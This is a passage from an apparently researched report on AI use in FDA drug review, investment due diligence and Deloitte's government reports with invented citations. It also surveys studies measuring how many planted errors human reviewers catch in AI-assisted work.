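The officials did give an accuracy figure for another task, redacting documents that the public requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA must remove trade secrets and other confidential information before releasing these documents. The officials said AI-assisted redaction has reached 98% accuracy, but Turow's account doesn't specify whether this means 98% of words, passages or documents, or whether it includes corrections by staff.

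If the figure applies to passages, 10,000 passages contain 200 errors. How much harm they do depends on which kind of error they are. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 passages are confidential:

| Tool | Confidential passages released | Harmless passages removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes too much | 0 | 200 | 98% |
| Removes too little | 200 | 0 | 98% |
| Removes nothing | 500 | 0 | 95% |

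When a tool removes too much, it inconveniences the people who requested the documents, but the FDA can release the missing passages later. The tool that removes too little discloses 40% of the confidential passages, and the agency cannot undo the harm once a competitor has learned a manufacturing method. Chew and colleagues warn that a company's remedies after such a disclosure may be limited. A more useful figure would be the share of confidential passages that the process misses.

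The FDA receives 12,000 requests a year, and the number is growing by 20% annually (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). If 2% of the responses contained an error, there would be 240 faulty responses a year. Staff could limit the damage by rereading what the tool leaves visible in the documents most likely to contain secrets, such as descriptions of how a company makes its drug.

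### The FDA's case for Elsa

Officials said at the conference that FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, past decisions and submissions. If Elsa halved that time, each reviewer would have another quarter of the week to judge the evidence. Makary said that in one pilot, AI did in six minutes what would normally take a reviewer two to three days (Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI*). As with Takeda's drafts, that time appears to cover only the model's part of the work.

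The FDA also has more submissions to review and fewer people to review them. *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Clinical Research News, 2026) estimates that submissions have doubled in 20 years and may double again in the next 20. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The shortage makes a fast tool more useful but leaves reviewers less time to check its output.

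The case for using Elsa is strongest for work that would otherwise not get done. Reviewers rarely have time to compare every statement in a sponsor's summary with thousands of pages of study reports. A model with access to both could list results that appear in the reports but not in the summary, for reviewers to check. It would miss some, but reviewers would still know more than they would without the list.

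A pilot announced in May 2026 uses AI to pick low-risk factories for one-day inspections. If the tool misjudges a factory, an inspector still visits it and would notice problems such as insects and leaves in the building within a day. The pilot would be much riskier if the factories rated low-risk received no visit at all.

The FDA's claim that its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" in Elsa is hard to accept. If Elsa summarises 10,000 pages, a reviewer would have to read all of them to verify the inputs, and the tool would save her hardly any time. Reviewers presumably check the passages that Elsa cites and anything that looks odd. That may be enough for a history of past submissions, but it is a weak check on a safety summary.

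### Contesting a review that used a model

During a review, the FDA sends the sponsor questions, and the sponsor cannot tell whether a reviewer or Elsa came up with them. Suppose Elsa finds an old report of heart damage from a loosely related drug and suggests a question about it, which the reviewer passes on. The sponsor may spend weeks on an answer, thinking that an expert considers the risk plausible, when a short call could have settled the matter. The question may also lead the reviewer to see a problem where there is none. Chew and colleagues expect this to happen more with new kinds of treatment, such as psychedelic drugs, because Elsa may rely too heavily on older drugs for comparison. Unusual grant proposals had a similar disadvantage in the "la Caixa" screen.

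US administrative law gives the sponsor some protection. The FDA must give reasons for its decisions, and courts review those decisions on the *administrative record*, the material the agency had when it made them. If the FDA refused a drug because of a study that does not exist, the sponsor could win a challenge without proving that a model invented the study. The sponsor can also ask the FDA to explain an odd question in writing, or to have a human expert decide whether the question is relevant.

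These rights are less useful when a reviewer makes a mistake because of something they didn't read. If Elsa's summary omits the analysis that answers an objection, the FDA's letter may look well reasoned, and only Elsa's prompts and outputs would reveal what went wrong. Chew and colleagues therefore advise sponsors to ask the FDA to keep the outputs and the reviewer's reasons for relying on them in the record. They note that prompts "may" become part of the record, so a sponsor can't count on seeing them.

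Sponsors will also contest only the errors that hurt them. If Elsa's summary omits a side effect, the company has no reason to complain and may not know about the mistake. Patients, who would be harmed by it, take no part in the review. Better appeal rights would therefore do little for safety. To find such errors, the FDA would have to check its own work, for example by having a second reviewer read a random sample of safety reports without Elsa and compare the findings with Elsa's.

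FDA officials had said publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the conference they acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters and milder "untitled letters" about drug advertising. Turow advises companies to look for signs of AI reasoning in such letters. NIH's difficulty with AI detectors shows that wording is poor evidence of who wrote a text, so a company would do better to check each factual claim.

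### Writing for the model that reads

Hogan Lovells says sponsors should expect the FDA to query their meeting packages with AI instead of reading them from start to finish. Fakhouri says that if companies knew how the agency used AI, they could label their data to suit both reviewers and their AI assistants. Turow reports that some manufacturers already build tools to analyse submissions before filing.

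Much of this would help human readers too. A sponsor that finds two different patient numbers for the same trial can correct them before filing, and clear labels make any table easier to use. But the same tools could help a company make bad news less visible. In the earlier example of liver damage in monkeys, the company could write 20 versions of the paragraph, have a model summarise each one, and submit the version with the mildest summary. A reviewer who read only Elsa's summary might then miss the damage, even though the full section would still report it.

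The FDA could make this harder by having reviewers ask Elsa the same question in several ways and read the most important safety sections themselves. Telling companies which tasks Elsa performs would help honest sponsors prepare, but the exact prompts would be easier to exploit if the FDA published them.

### Keeping competitors' files apart

The FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's. The agency stresses that Elsa does not train on companies' data, which prevents the model from memorising that data. However, Elsa can retrieve text from files it was not trained on. If the collection it searches includes a competitor's file, a question about one company's drug could bring up a passage about the competitor's drug.

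Eglovitch reports that Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, said HALO separates data by centre. That would not keep apart data on two similar cancer drugs under review at the same centre. The FDA may also have narrower controls, and its record of retrievals should help it trace a leak. But Turow points out that the old systems kept some files apart only because they were clumsy to use, and HALO removes that accidental protection.

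### Rules, disclosure and the change of leadership

Most of the rules that Chew and colleagues list are older than language models. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and agencies must keep proper records and protect their computer systems. These laws apply whether or not staff use AI, but they set no accuracy standard for a model's summaries. The FDA's seven-step test for sponsors' models does not cover Elsa.

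The FDA discloses its use of AI in general terms. In November 2026, it said that staff can use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). A sponsor can't learn from this whether or how staff used AI on its own application. Fakhouri considers the agency's transparency inadequate and thinks improvement depends on a senior official wanting it. Turow mentions Regulus, an AI initiative at the European Medicines Agency, but doesn't describe how staff there use it.

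Makary resigned in May 2026, the month Elsa 4.0 appeared, and Walsh and Mantha also left. Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, said that AI remained a priority but that Makary's informal statements were not official policy. By July, Fakhouri could not tell who was in charge of AI across the agency, and thought each centre might go back to its own approach. The FDA has since put some central oversight in place. In September it named Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*). It also now has two councils to oversee AI, one for external policy and one for internal operations.

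The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. Acting commissioner Diamantas resigned effective 4 December, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. His replacement, Sara Brenner, is also serving in an acting role, and the Senate is unlikely to confirm a permanent commissioner soon (CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*).

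Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) notes that policies an agency adopts informally are easier for new leaders to reverse. The FDA promised in a press release, days before Makary left, that experts verify Elsa's output. A written procedure would be harder to drop without notice. It could require reviewers to record when a question came from a model and which sources they read before sending it. This would also give sponsors something specific to request.

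## Investment memos and commissioned reports

Investment firms rarely show their memos to the companies they turn down, whereas a drug company that the FDA turns down can ask for the reasons. The best evidence on AI in this kind of work therefore comes from tests in which models do analysts' tasks, and from two reports that governments paid the consulting firm Deloitte to write, which cited research that did not exist.

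### What a memo on a drug company contains

A memo on a drug company summarises the trial results, lists the competing drugs, estimates what the drug is worth, and argues for or against investing. A firm can use an AI model for any of these parts.

| Part of the memo | What a model can do | What a person can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Extract outcomes, patient numbers and side effects | The page behind each figure, plus a search for missing trials |
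| Competitors | List rival drugs with their makers and stage of testing | The source of each entry, plus a separate search for missing drugs |
| Valuation | Build the spreadsheet and propose the inputs | A recalculation, and the source of each input |
| Recommendation | Write the argument | The facts it cites; for the judgement, at best the result years later |

Extracting trial results is much like building the dose table for a Clinical Summary, except that the investment team works mostly from files the company has chosen to share. A model could copy every figure in those files correctly and still miss a failed trial the company left out, so someone should also search the public trial registries.

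### One input that reverses the advice

Suppose a drug will be worth $1,000 million if regulators approve it, and finishing the tests will cost $100 million. For simplicity, assume the investor spends the full $100 million whether or not the drug succeeds.

expected value = chance of approval × value after approval − cost of testing

With a 15% chance of approval, the expected value is 0.15 × $1,000 million − $100 million, or $50 million, and the memo recommends investing. Suppose the model takes the chance of approval from a table of past success rates, but uses the 8% from the row for the wrong group of diseases. The expected value falls to −$20 million, and the memo recommends against investing, although every other number in it is right.

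The advice changes at a success rate of 10%, and each percentage point is worth $10 million. The advice would also reverse if the value after approval fell by a third, to about $667 million. But a committee is likely to argue about the market size and to treat a success rate from a table as settled.

A reviewer can spot the mistake in a minute if the memo names the table and row that "8%" came from and she asks whether that row fits the drug. If the memo gives only the figure, she has nothing to compare it with. She would find nothing wrong if she checked only that the table exists and contains the figure, because both are true. The models that read papers about a heart-muscle protein often made this kind of mistake.

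The structure of the calculation matters as much as the inputs. Suppose the $100 million pays for a $40 million trial with a 20% chance of success, followed by a $60 million trial with a 40% chance. The overall chance is still 8%, but an investor who stops after a failed first trial will spend only $52 million on average ($40 million plus 20% of $60 million). The expected value is then plus $28 million, so investing would look worthwhile even with the wrong success rate. No source contains the right structure for a particular deal, so someone who understands drug development has to decide whether the model's spreadsheet describes the choices the investor will have.

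### Finding the competing drugs

The $1,000 million also depends on how many rival drugs will share the market. *LLM-Based Agents for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (2025) tested how many of these rivals AI agents can find. The researchers turned five years of memos from a private biotech fund into lists of competing drugs for each disease. Their own product, Bioptic Agent, found 83% of the listed drugs, compared with 65% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 60% for Perplexity Labs.

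At one investment fund, the time for a competitive analysis fell from 2.5 days to about three hours. That is a large gain, about sevenfold if a day is eight working hours. The researchers' figure of roughly 20-fold assumes 24-hour days. The more serious problem is that even the best system missed 17% of competitors, and one overlooked drug in late-stage trials could take much of the market.

A newer study suggests that the source of the data matters more than the instructions. In *AI Scientists Are Only as Good as Their Evidence*, Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 assess 13 drug candidates under three conditions. With only web search, the agent found 25% of the competitors on the answer key. In the second condition, it also had public databases and detailed instructions for valuing drugs. In the third, it could search the commercial database of Noah AI, Wang's employer, and found 96%.

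Much of that 96% is circular, because Noah AI drafted the answer key from the same family of commercial data before experts checked and extended it. The second version's 38% is also generous, because Wang credited it with everything the web-only version had found. On the cases that all three versions completed, it found 23% on its own, slightly fewer than the web-only version. The low results are more informative than the high one, because they show that an agent with ordinary web access missed most of the drugs that a paying subscriber could have seen.

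A reader would not have noticed the difference in coverage from the reports. Three AI judges rated how well a sceptical chief scientist could act on each report. They gave the first two versions about 7 out of 10 each, and the version with the commercial data 7.65. The judges had the facts of each case and were told to look for omissions, yet they rated a report that covered a quarter of the field nearly as useful as one that covered almost all of it.

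Wang responded by multiplying each quality score by the share of competitors found, and the Noah AI version then scored 7.43 against 2.57 for the second version. This measure favours whoever owns the list of competitors used for scoring. By a simpler measure, the second and third versions did equally well, with 89% of recommendations falling within the range that experts considered acceptable. The commercial data made the reports more complete without making the recommendations more acceptable.

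None of the versions recommended a drug it should have rejected. But the web-only agent wrongly rejected every opportunity in which a proven type of drug could treat a disease that few competitors were working on. An investment firm would have trouble noticing this bias because it doesn't lose money on the companies it turns down.

### Results on analysts' tasks

Several tests from 2026 cover more of an analyst's job. The broadest is *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026). Former investment analysts and bankers wrote its 220 research questions and 11,543 criteria for judging the answers, about 52 per question. Each criterion is something a good answer should contain, and three AI models vote on whether the answer contains it. One easy question is how many people US Steel employs. One of the hardest requires a list of large biotech companies with late-stage trial results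 in 2025, ranked by how much analysts disagree about their share prices, followed by a detailed analysis of trading in the top company.

The best system, which belongs to Samaya AI, the company that built the test, met 56.0% of the criteria. Claude Fable 5 came first among the general models, with 49.2%, and the openly available Kimi K3 reached 46.4% at less than a quarter of the cost. On questions that require searching for suitable companies, no system met more than 33% of the criteria. A criterion can go unmet because a fact is wrong or because it is missing, and the score doesn't separate the two. An answer may also lose points for a reasonable choice that the experts did not make.

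Claude Opus 4.8 met 33.0% of the criteria with ordinary web search and 45.0% with finance tools that included company filings and a calculator. A firm that tries a model in a chat window may therefore learn little about how it will perform inside a specialised product. Zhang and colleagues also found that Fable 5 often opened web addresses from memory instead of searching. These attempts failed more often, partly because the model had made up the address.

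Reaching the right answer through faulty steps is a particular danger in a valuation. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) addresses this by giving points for each separately checkable step of an analyst's calculation. In the drug example, a model that read the wrong row would lose points for that step even if a second mistake cancelled the first.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can produce finished work, such as a valuation in a spreadsheet and slides presenting it. Its 100 tasks, developed with 502 current and former investment bankers, took bankers five hours on average. Most tasks are graded on more than 100 criteria, and a critical criterion counts ten times as much as one that is nice to have. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers considered none of its work ready to send to a client. One common failure was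 inconsistency between files.

The 0% result may be less bad than it sounds, because a draft that needs an hour of corrections counts the same as a useless one. It means a bank should not send the work out unchecked, but it doesn't measure how much time the drafts would save. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorganChase compared AI reports with ones that investors pay for. They collected 100 reports by professional analysts at two firms on 25 large US companies, and had four AI research agents from 2025 write matching ones. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), analysts at one firm averaged 2.84 and the best agent averaged 2.31. The agents' revenue forecasts were off by 19–25%, compared with 11% for the analysts. Depending on the agent, 11–34% of the claims in the AI reports did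 not appear in the sources they cited.

### Whether the investment turned out well

Most of these tests don't measure whether an investment decision turns out to be right, which is what an investor cares about most. Zhang and colleagues excluded questions about the future so that the right answers would not depend on later events. The bankers' criteria measure the quality of the work. Wang points out that nobody will know for years whether backing a drug was right.

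Haque and colleagues compared recommendations with later share prices and found that the four agents did better than the analysts, although the agents' reports were worse. Six months after the reports, prices had moved in the recommended direction for 53% of the analysts' "buy" and "sell" ratings. For the agents, the figure ranged from 62% to 77%.

This is weak evidence that the agents are better investors. The sample covers 25 companies over two quarters, and in a rising market an agent that recommends buying almost everything will look skilled. The agents also wrote their reports retrospectively. The researchers told them to use only information from before each analyst's report, and nearly all the sources they cited were from before then, but an agent can be influenced by a later article without citing it. The result does suggest that testing how well a report is argued is a poor way to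 judge whether its recommendation is profitable, and vice versa.

A firm learns even more slowly from investments in drugs. If a fund backs ten drugs and correctly estimates that each has a 15% chance of approval, there is a 20% chance that regulators will approve none of them. If the true chance is 8%, this rises to 43%. A fund whose ten drugs all fail therefore can't tell whether it overestimated their chances or was unlucky.

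An investor could learn more about the accuracy of its estimates by recording one for every drug it considers, including those it rejects. Other investors may pay for trials of the rejected drugs, and regulators publish their approvals. Among 200 drugs, a 15% chance of approval would lead to about 30 approvals and an 8% chance to about 16, so the results would probably show which estimate was closer.

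### What US advisers owe their clients

Investors can hold an adviser responsible before the outcome of an investment is known. In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers, explained in 2019 that the duty of care requires them to investigate an investment well enough that their advice is not based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The duty also applies to firms that manage venture capital funds, even those that do not have to register with the SEC.

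An adviser's duty is to investigate reasonably, so if she traced the 15% to a suitable group of diseases, she has probably done her job even if the drug fails. She would find it hard to argue that her investigation was reasonable if she had copied 8% from a model's draft and couldn't say where it came from, and blaming the model's supplier would not change that.

The SEC has mostly relied on this general duty to cover AI. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that arise when firms use predictive technology to influence investors, but it withdrew it in June 2025. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, told its members in June 2024 that its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. In a December 2025 report, FINRA suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which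 model version they used, and have people review the results. Firms should check for newer statements before relying on these.

Neither body has said how many errors are acceptable or how thorough a review must be. In the drug example, the logs could show whether the model found the 8% in a table or made it up.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The duties of a consulting firm that advises a government on policy come mainly from its contract and professional standards, since it is not acting as an investment adviser. But its work is similar to an investment adviser's, because the client pays for research and a recommendation and usually can't repeat the research itself.

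In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises people on welfare for not meeting their obligations. The 237-page report appeared in July 2025 and cost A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book that did not exist, on a subject outside her field. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the press, according to The Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

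The worst error was a false quotation from a judge's orders in a court case. The report attributed two sentences about the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26, but the orders contain neither those sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. The report also misspelt the judge's name. Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the invented books because the report was in effect a check on whether the department was obeying the law.

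Three days before the date of the final report, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with the footnotes, according to emails the department released. Nine concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official was checking the formatting, but not whether the cited works existed or supported the text. Looking up all 138 footnotes, at five minutes each, would have taken about a day and a half of work.

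Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used two AI tools at the end of the project for what it called "publishing related tasks". They used the tools to shorten one summary of the court case, complete draft citations and put the citations into a standard style. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Completing a citation means supplying facts, such as a title or a year, and a model that lacks those facts may invent them. Both tasks seemed safe to delegate because they were narrow and the staff had sources at hand to check the results against. But the staff thought of the work as formatting, so they probably checked it less carefully than they would have checked research.

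The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. Deloitte also wrote that it had told the department the cause of the errors. The department disputed this, saying that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed.

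In late September Deloitte delivered a corrected version. It had fixed the footnotes and reference list, rewritten the summary of the court case, and edited the wording elsewhere. It also added a disclosure about AI. In its letter, Deloitte said this described the approved tool for analysing code, and did not list any disclosure of the tools that had caused the errors.

On its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department's own check had marked dozens of entries for review, though many had minor faults such as a wrong date. The report's findings and recommendations stayed the same.

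The findings may well be sound, since they rested largely on analysis of the system's code, internal documents and interviews. But a reference that can be removed without changing the findings was not supporting them. Rudge called such references "tokens of legitimacy". The department's checking table lists some of the replacements Deloitte proposed, including a real article about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office in place of an invented one about personal responsibility in social security. Looking for a source after writing the conclusion can turn up a real one that doesn't support the claim. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review of the corrected report, so nobody outside the firm and its client is known to have tested whether the conclusions held.

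### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan by Deloitte for dealing with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four of the cited papers did not exist or could not be found.

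Reporters confirmed this by asking the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, said her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study the plan cited and never had the financial data for it. Gail Tomblin Murphy said another paper under her name did not exist, and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed as authors. The owner of a medical journal later confirmed that a third paper had not appeared in the journal.

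These references supported more important claims than many of the Australian ones. The plan cited the two invented economic studies to claim that paying staff to stay costs less than replacing them, and that local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy. A government could reasonably base its spending on such claims. They may be true, but like the 8% in the valuation, they had no valid source.

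Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations", not to write the plan, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The province asked the firm to review the whole plan (The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*). Deloitte corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations. It did not say what other evidence showed that local recruitment saves money.

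The province was in a weaker position than the Australian department to get a refund. Its 2023 contract did not mention AI, and in March 2026 it was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). In August a watchdog said it could not investigate Deloitte's use of AI. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, also reported that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the newspaper's findings. Accepting that help left the government poorly placed to judge Deloitte's mistakes.

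Companies bidding for the province's contracts must now say whether and how they will use AI, and the province can audit that use. These rules would have given officials a reason to look more closely, but would not have exposed any false references. To expose them more directly, a contract could require the supplier to provide a copy of every source, with the relevant passage marked. Investment firms could ask the same of their own analysts. In both Deloitte cases, outsiders found the errors because the governments had published the reports, but outsiders will not see a confidential memo.

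## How many errors a human check finds

Deloitte's staff reviewed the citations an AI tool had completed for the Australian report and missed some of the false ones. Nearly every rule on using AI for grants, drugs and investments relies on this kind of check, in which a person reads a model's output and decides whether to accept it. Few organisations know how many errors their reviewers catch. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report.

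### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers found about 30% of the major errors, averaging 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training two of the three groups of reviewers after the first paper made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and also found that training did not improve the quality of reviews, though results varied widely between trials.

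The counts are low partly because a journal reviewer can stop once she has good reason to reject a paper. In an earlier BMJ test, none of 300 reviewers reported more than five of eight planted errors. One of those reviewers explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that their review had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. Someone checking a safety summary for a regulator, however, has to find every error.

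Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

### Physicians given wrong advice

The "la Caixa" reviewers worried about automation bias, which may cause a person who has already read a model's answer to do worse than one who starts from the evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.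 For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Physicians given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

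The scores average all six cases, so the effect on the three with wrong advice was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The other group got correct advice on those cases, so some of the gap may come from that help rather than from automation bias. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

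Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

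Both experiments included many more errors than a good model would make, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a trial in working clinics. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. But the comparison didn't measure how many errors doctors caught, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

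A warning attached to each answer may reduce the harm. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, it is unclear which one helped.

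### Checking long documents written by models

A diagnostic case fits on a page, but a research report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to verify. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check reports that AI agents had written about questions in the specialists' fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among those to be checked. Of the hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, such as an invented reference, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification, and the other 23 were true. The specialists classified only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

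The specialists got 87 of the 143 claims right. This figure measures accuracy, but it also limits the share of the 120 planted errors they could have caught. If they got all 23 true claims right, they caught 64 errors, or 53%. If they got none of the true claims right, they caught 87, or 73%. About 60% is therefore a reasonable assumption for a motivated expert with limited time.

The specialists then reviewed the verdicts of three increasingly strong AI agents, with the agents' reasons, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first agent and 90.9% after the third. The percentages published for the different outcomes correspond to these numbers of claims after the first agent:

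| Specialists' first answer | Agent's verdict | Claims | Specialists right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent's wrong verdicts misled the specialists on only four of the 23 claims they had first got right. The specialists deferred much less than the radiologists did, probably because they had already committed to an answer and the researchers had warned them that the agents made mistakes. The last row suggests that a second look at a claim helps little without new evidence.

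Checkers may also do better if they can examine how the document was produced. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper about an AI agent's work and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and the code reported 21 faults in total, but only one matched a planted error, an average of 0.25 per person. The other four could also question an *audit agent*, a model with access to the full record of the work, and found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The groups were very small, and the researchers were testing their own tool. Some of the reported faults that did not match planted errors may also have been real.

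### Finished work that is still wrong

A planted error usually changes one number or sentence in otherwise sound work, but a model's own work can also go wrong in its overall design. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and rented processors for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

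The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce them. A checker who traced the sources and redid the calculations would therefore have found little wrong.

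The main faults were in what the agents chose to test and what they concluded from it. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. A reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent based its argument on a few traits it seemed to have hand-picked. An investment memo could fail in the same way if it compared the wrong drugs, even if every figure was traced and the spreadsheet was correct.

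The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and this AI review raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the one about hand-picked examples. But it listed them beside numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The human experts were better at judging which objections mattered most. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but it may reject every paper. Neither agent gave it a good one to assess, so we can't tell.

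The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

### What a clean sample proves

In a long file, reviewers often check only some of the claims. Suppose a file contains 2,000 claims, and a reviewer checks 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims is:

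chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, which still allows 20 errors in the file. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of claims checked. (The exact limit here is about 18 errors, because the sample makes up a sizeable part of the file.)

This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the claims she checks. If she catches only a share of them, the limit rises:

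highest plausible error rate = 3 / (claims checked × catch rate)

If a check catches 60% of errors, the limit is about 1.7%, or 33 errors in 2,000 claims. If it catches 30%, as the BMJ reviewers did, the limit is 3.3%, or 67 errors.

A low error rate gives little protection if one claim can decide the outcome. In the valuation of the drug company, a single wrong success rate reversed the recommendation. A random sample of 300 claims out of 2,000 has a 15% chance of including that claim, so a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in the claims she checks has only a 9% chance of finding the mistake. She should therefore check every claim that could change the recommendation. The team can identify these claims by varying each important figure within a plausible range and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

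One reader isn't enough for such claims, because at a 60% catch rate she misses 40% of the errors. Two such readers working separately would together miss only 16%, provided they don't tend to overlook the same errors.

Correcting the errors in a sample also leaves most of the file's errors in place. If the reviewer finds six errors in 300 claims, the best estimate for all 2,000 claims is 40 errors, or about 67 if she catches only 60% of them. In the second case, about 60 remain after she corrects the six. She should then have the whole file checked or the document redone.

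To estimate how many findings a draft omits, the reviewer has to sample the sources rather than the draft, just as staff can sample the patients or proposals that a model rejected. For example, she could randomly choose 300 study-report findings that the summary should include and look for each one in the draft.

These limits are of little use unless the organisation knows what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can estimate that share by planting errors, as Drapeau suggests for drug factories, but must remove them before anyone uses the document. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a model makes.

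### What each check can find

Each common check misses some kinds of error even if the person doing it is careful.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source tracing | Invented references, miscopied figures, claims that the source does not support | Omissions, errors in the source, a correct figure used for the wrong purpose |
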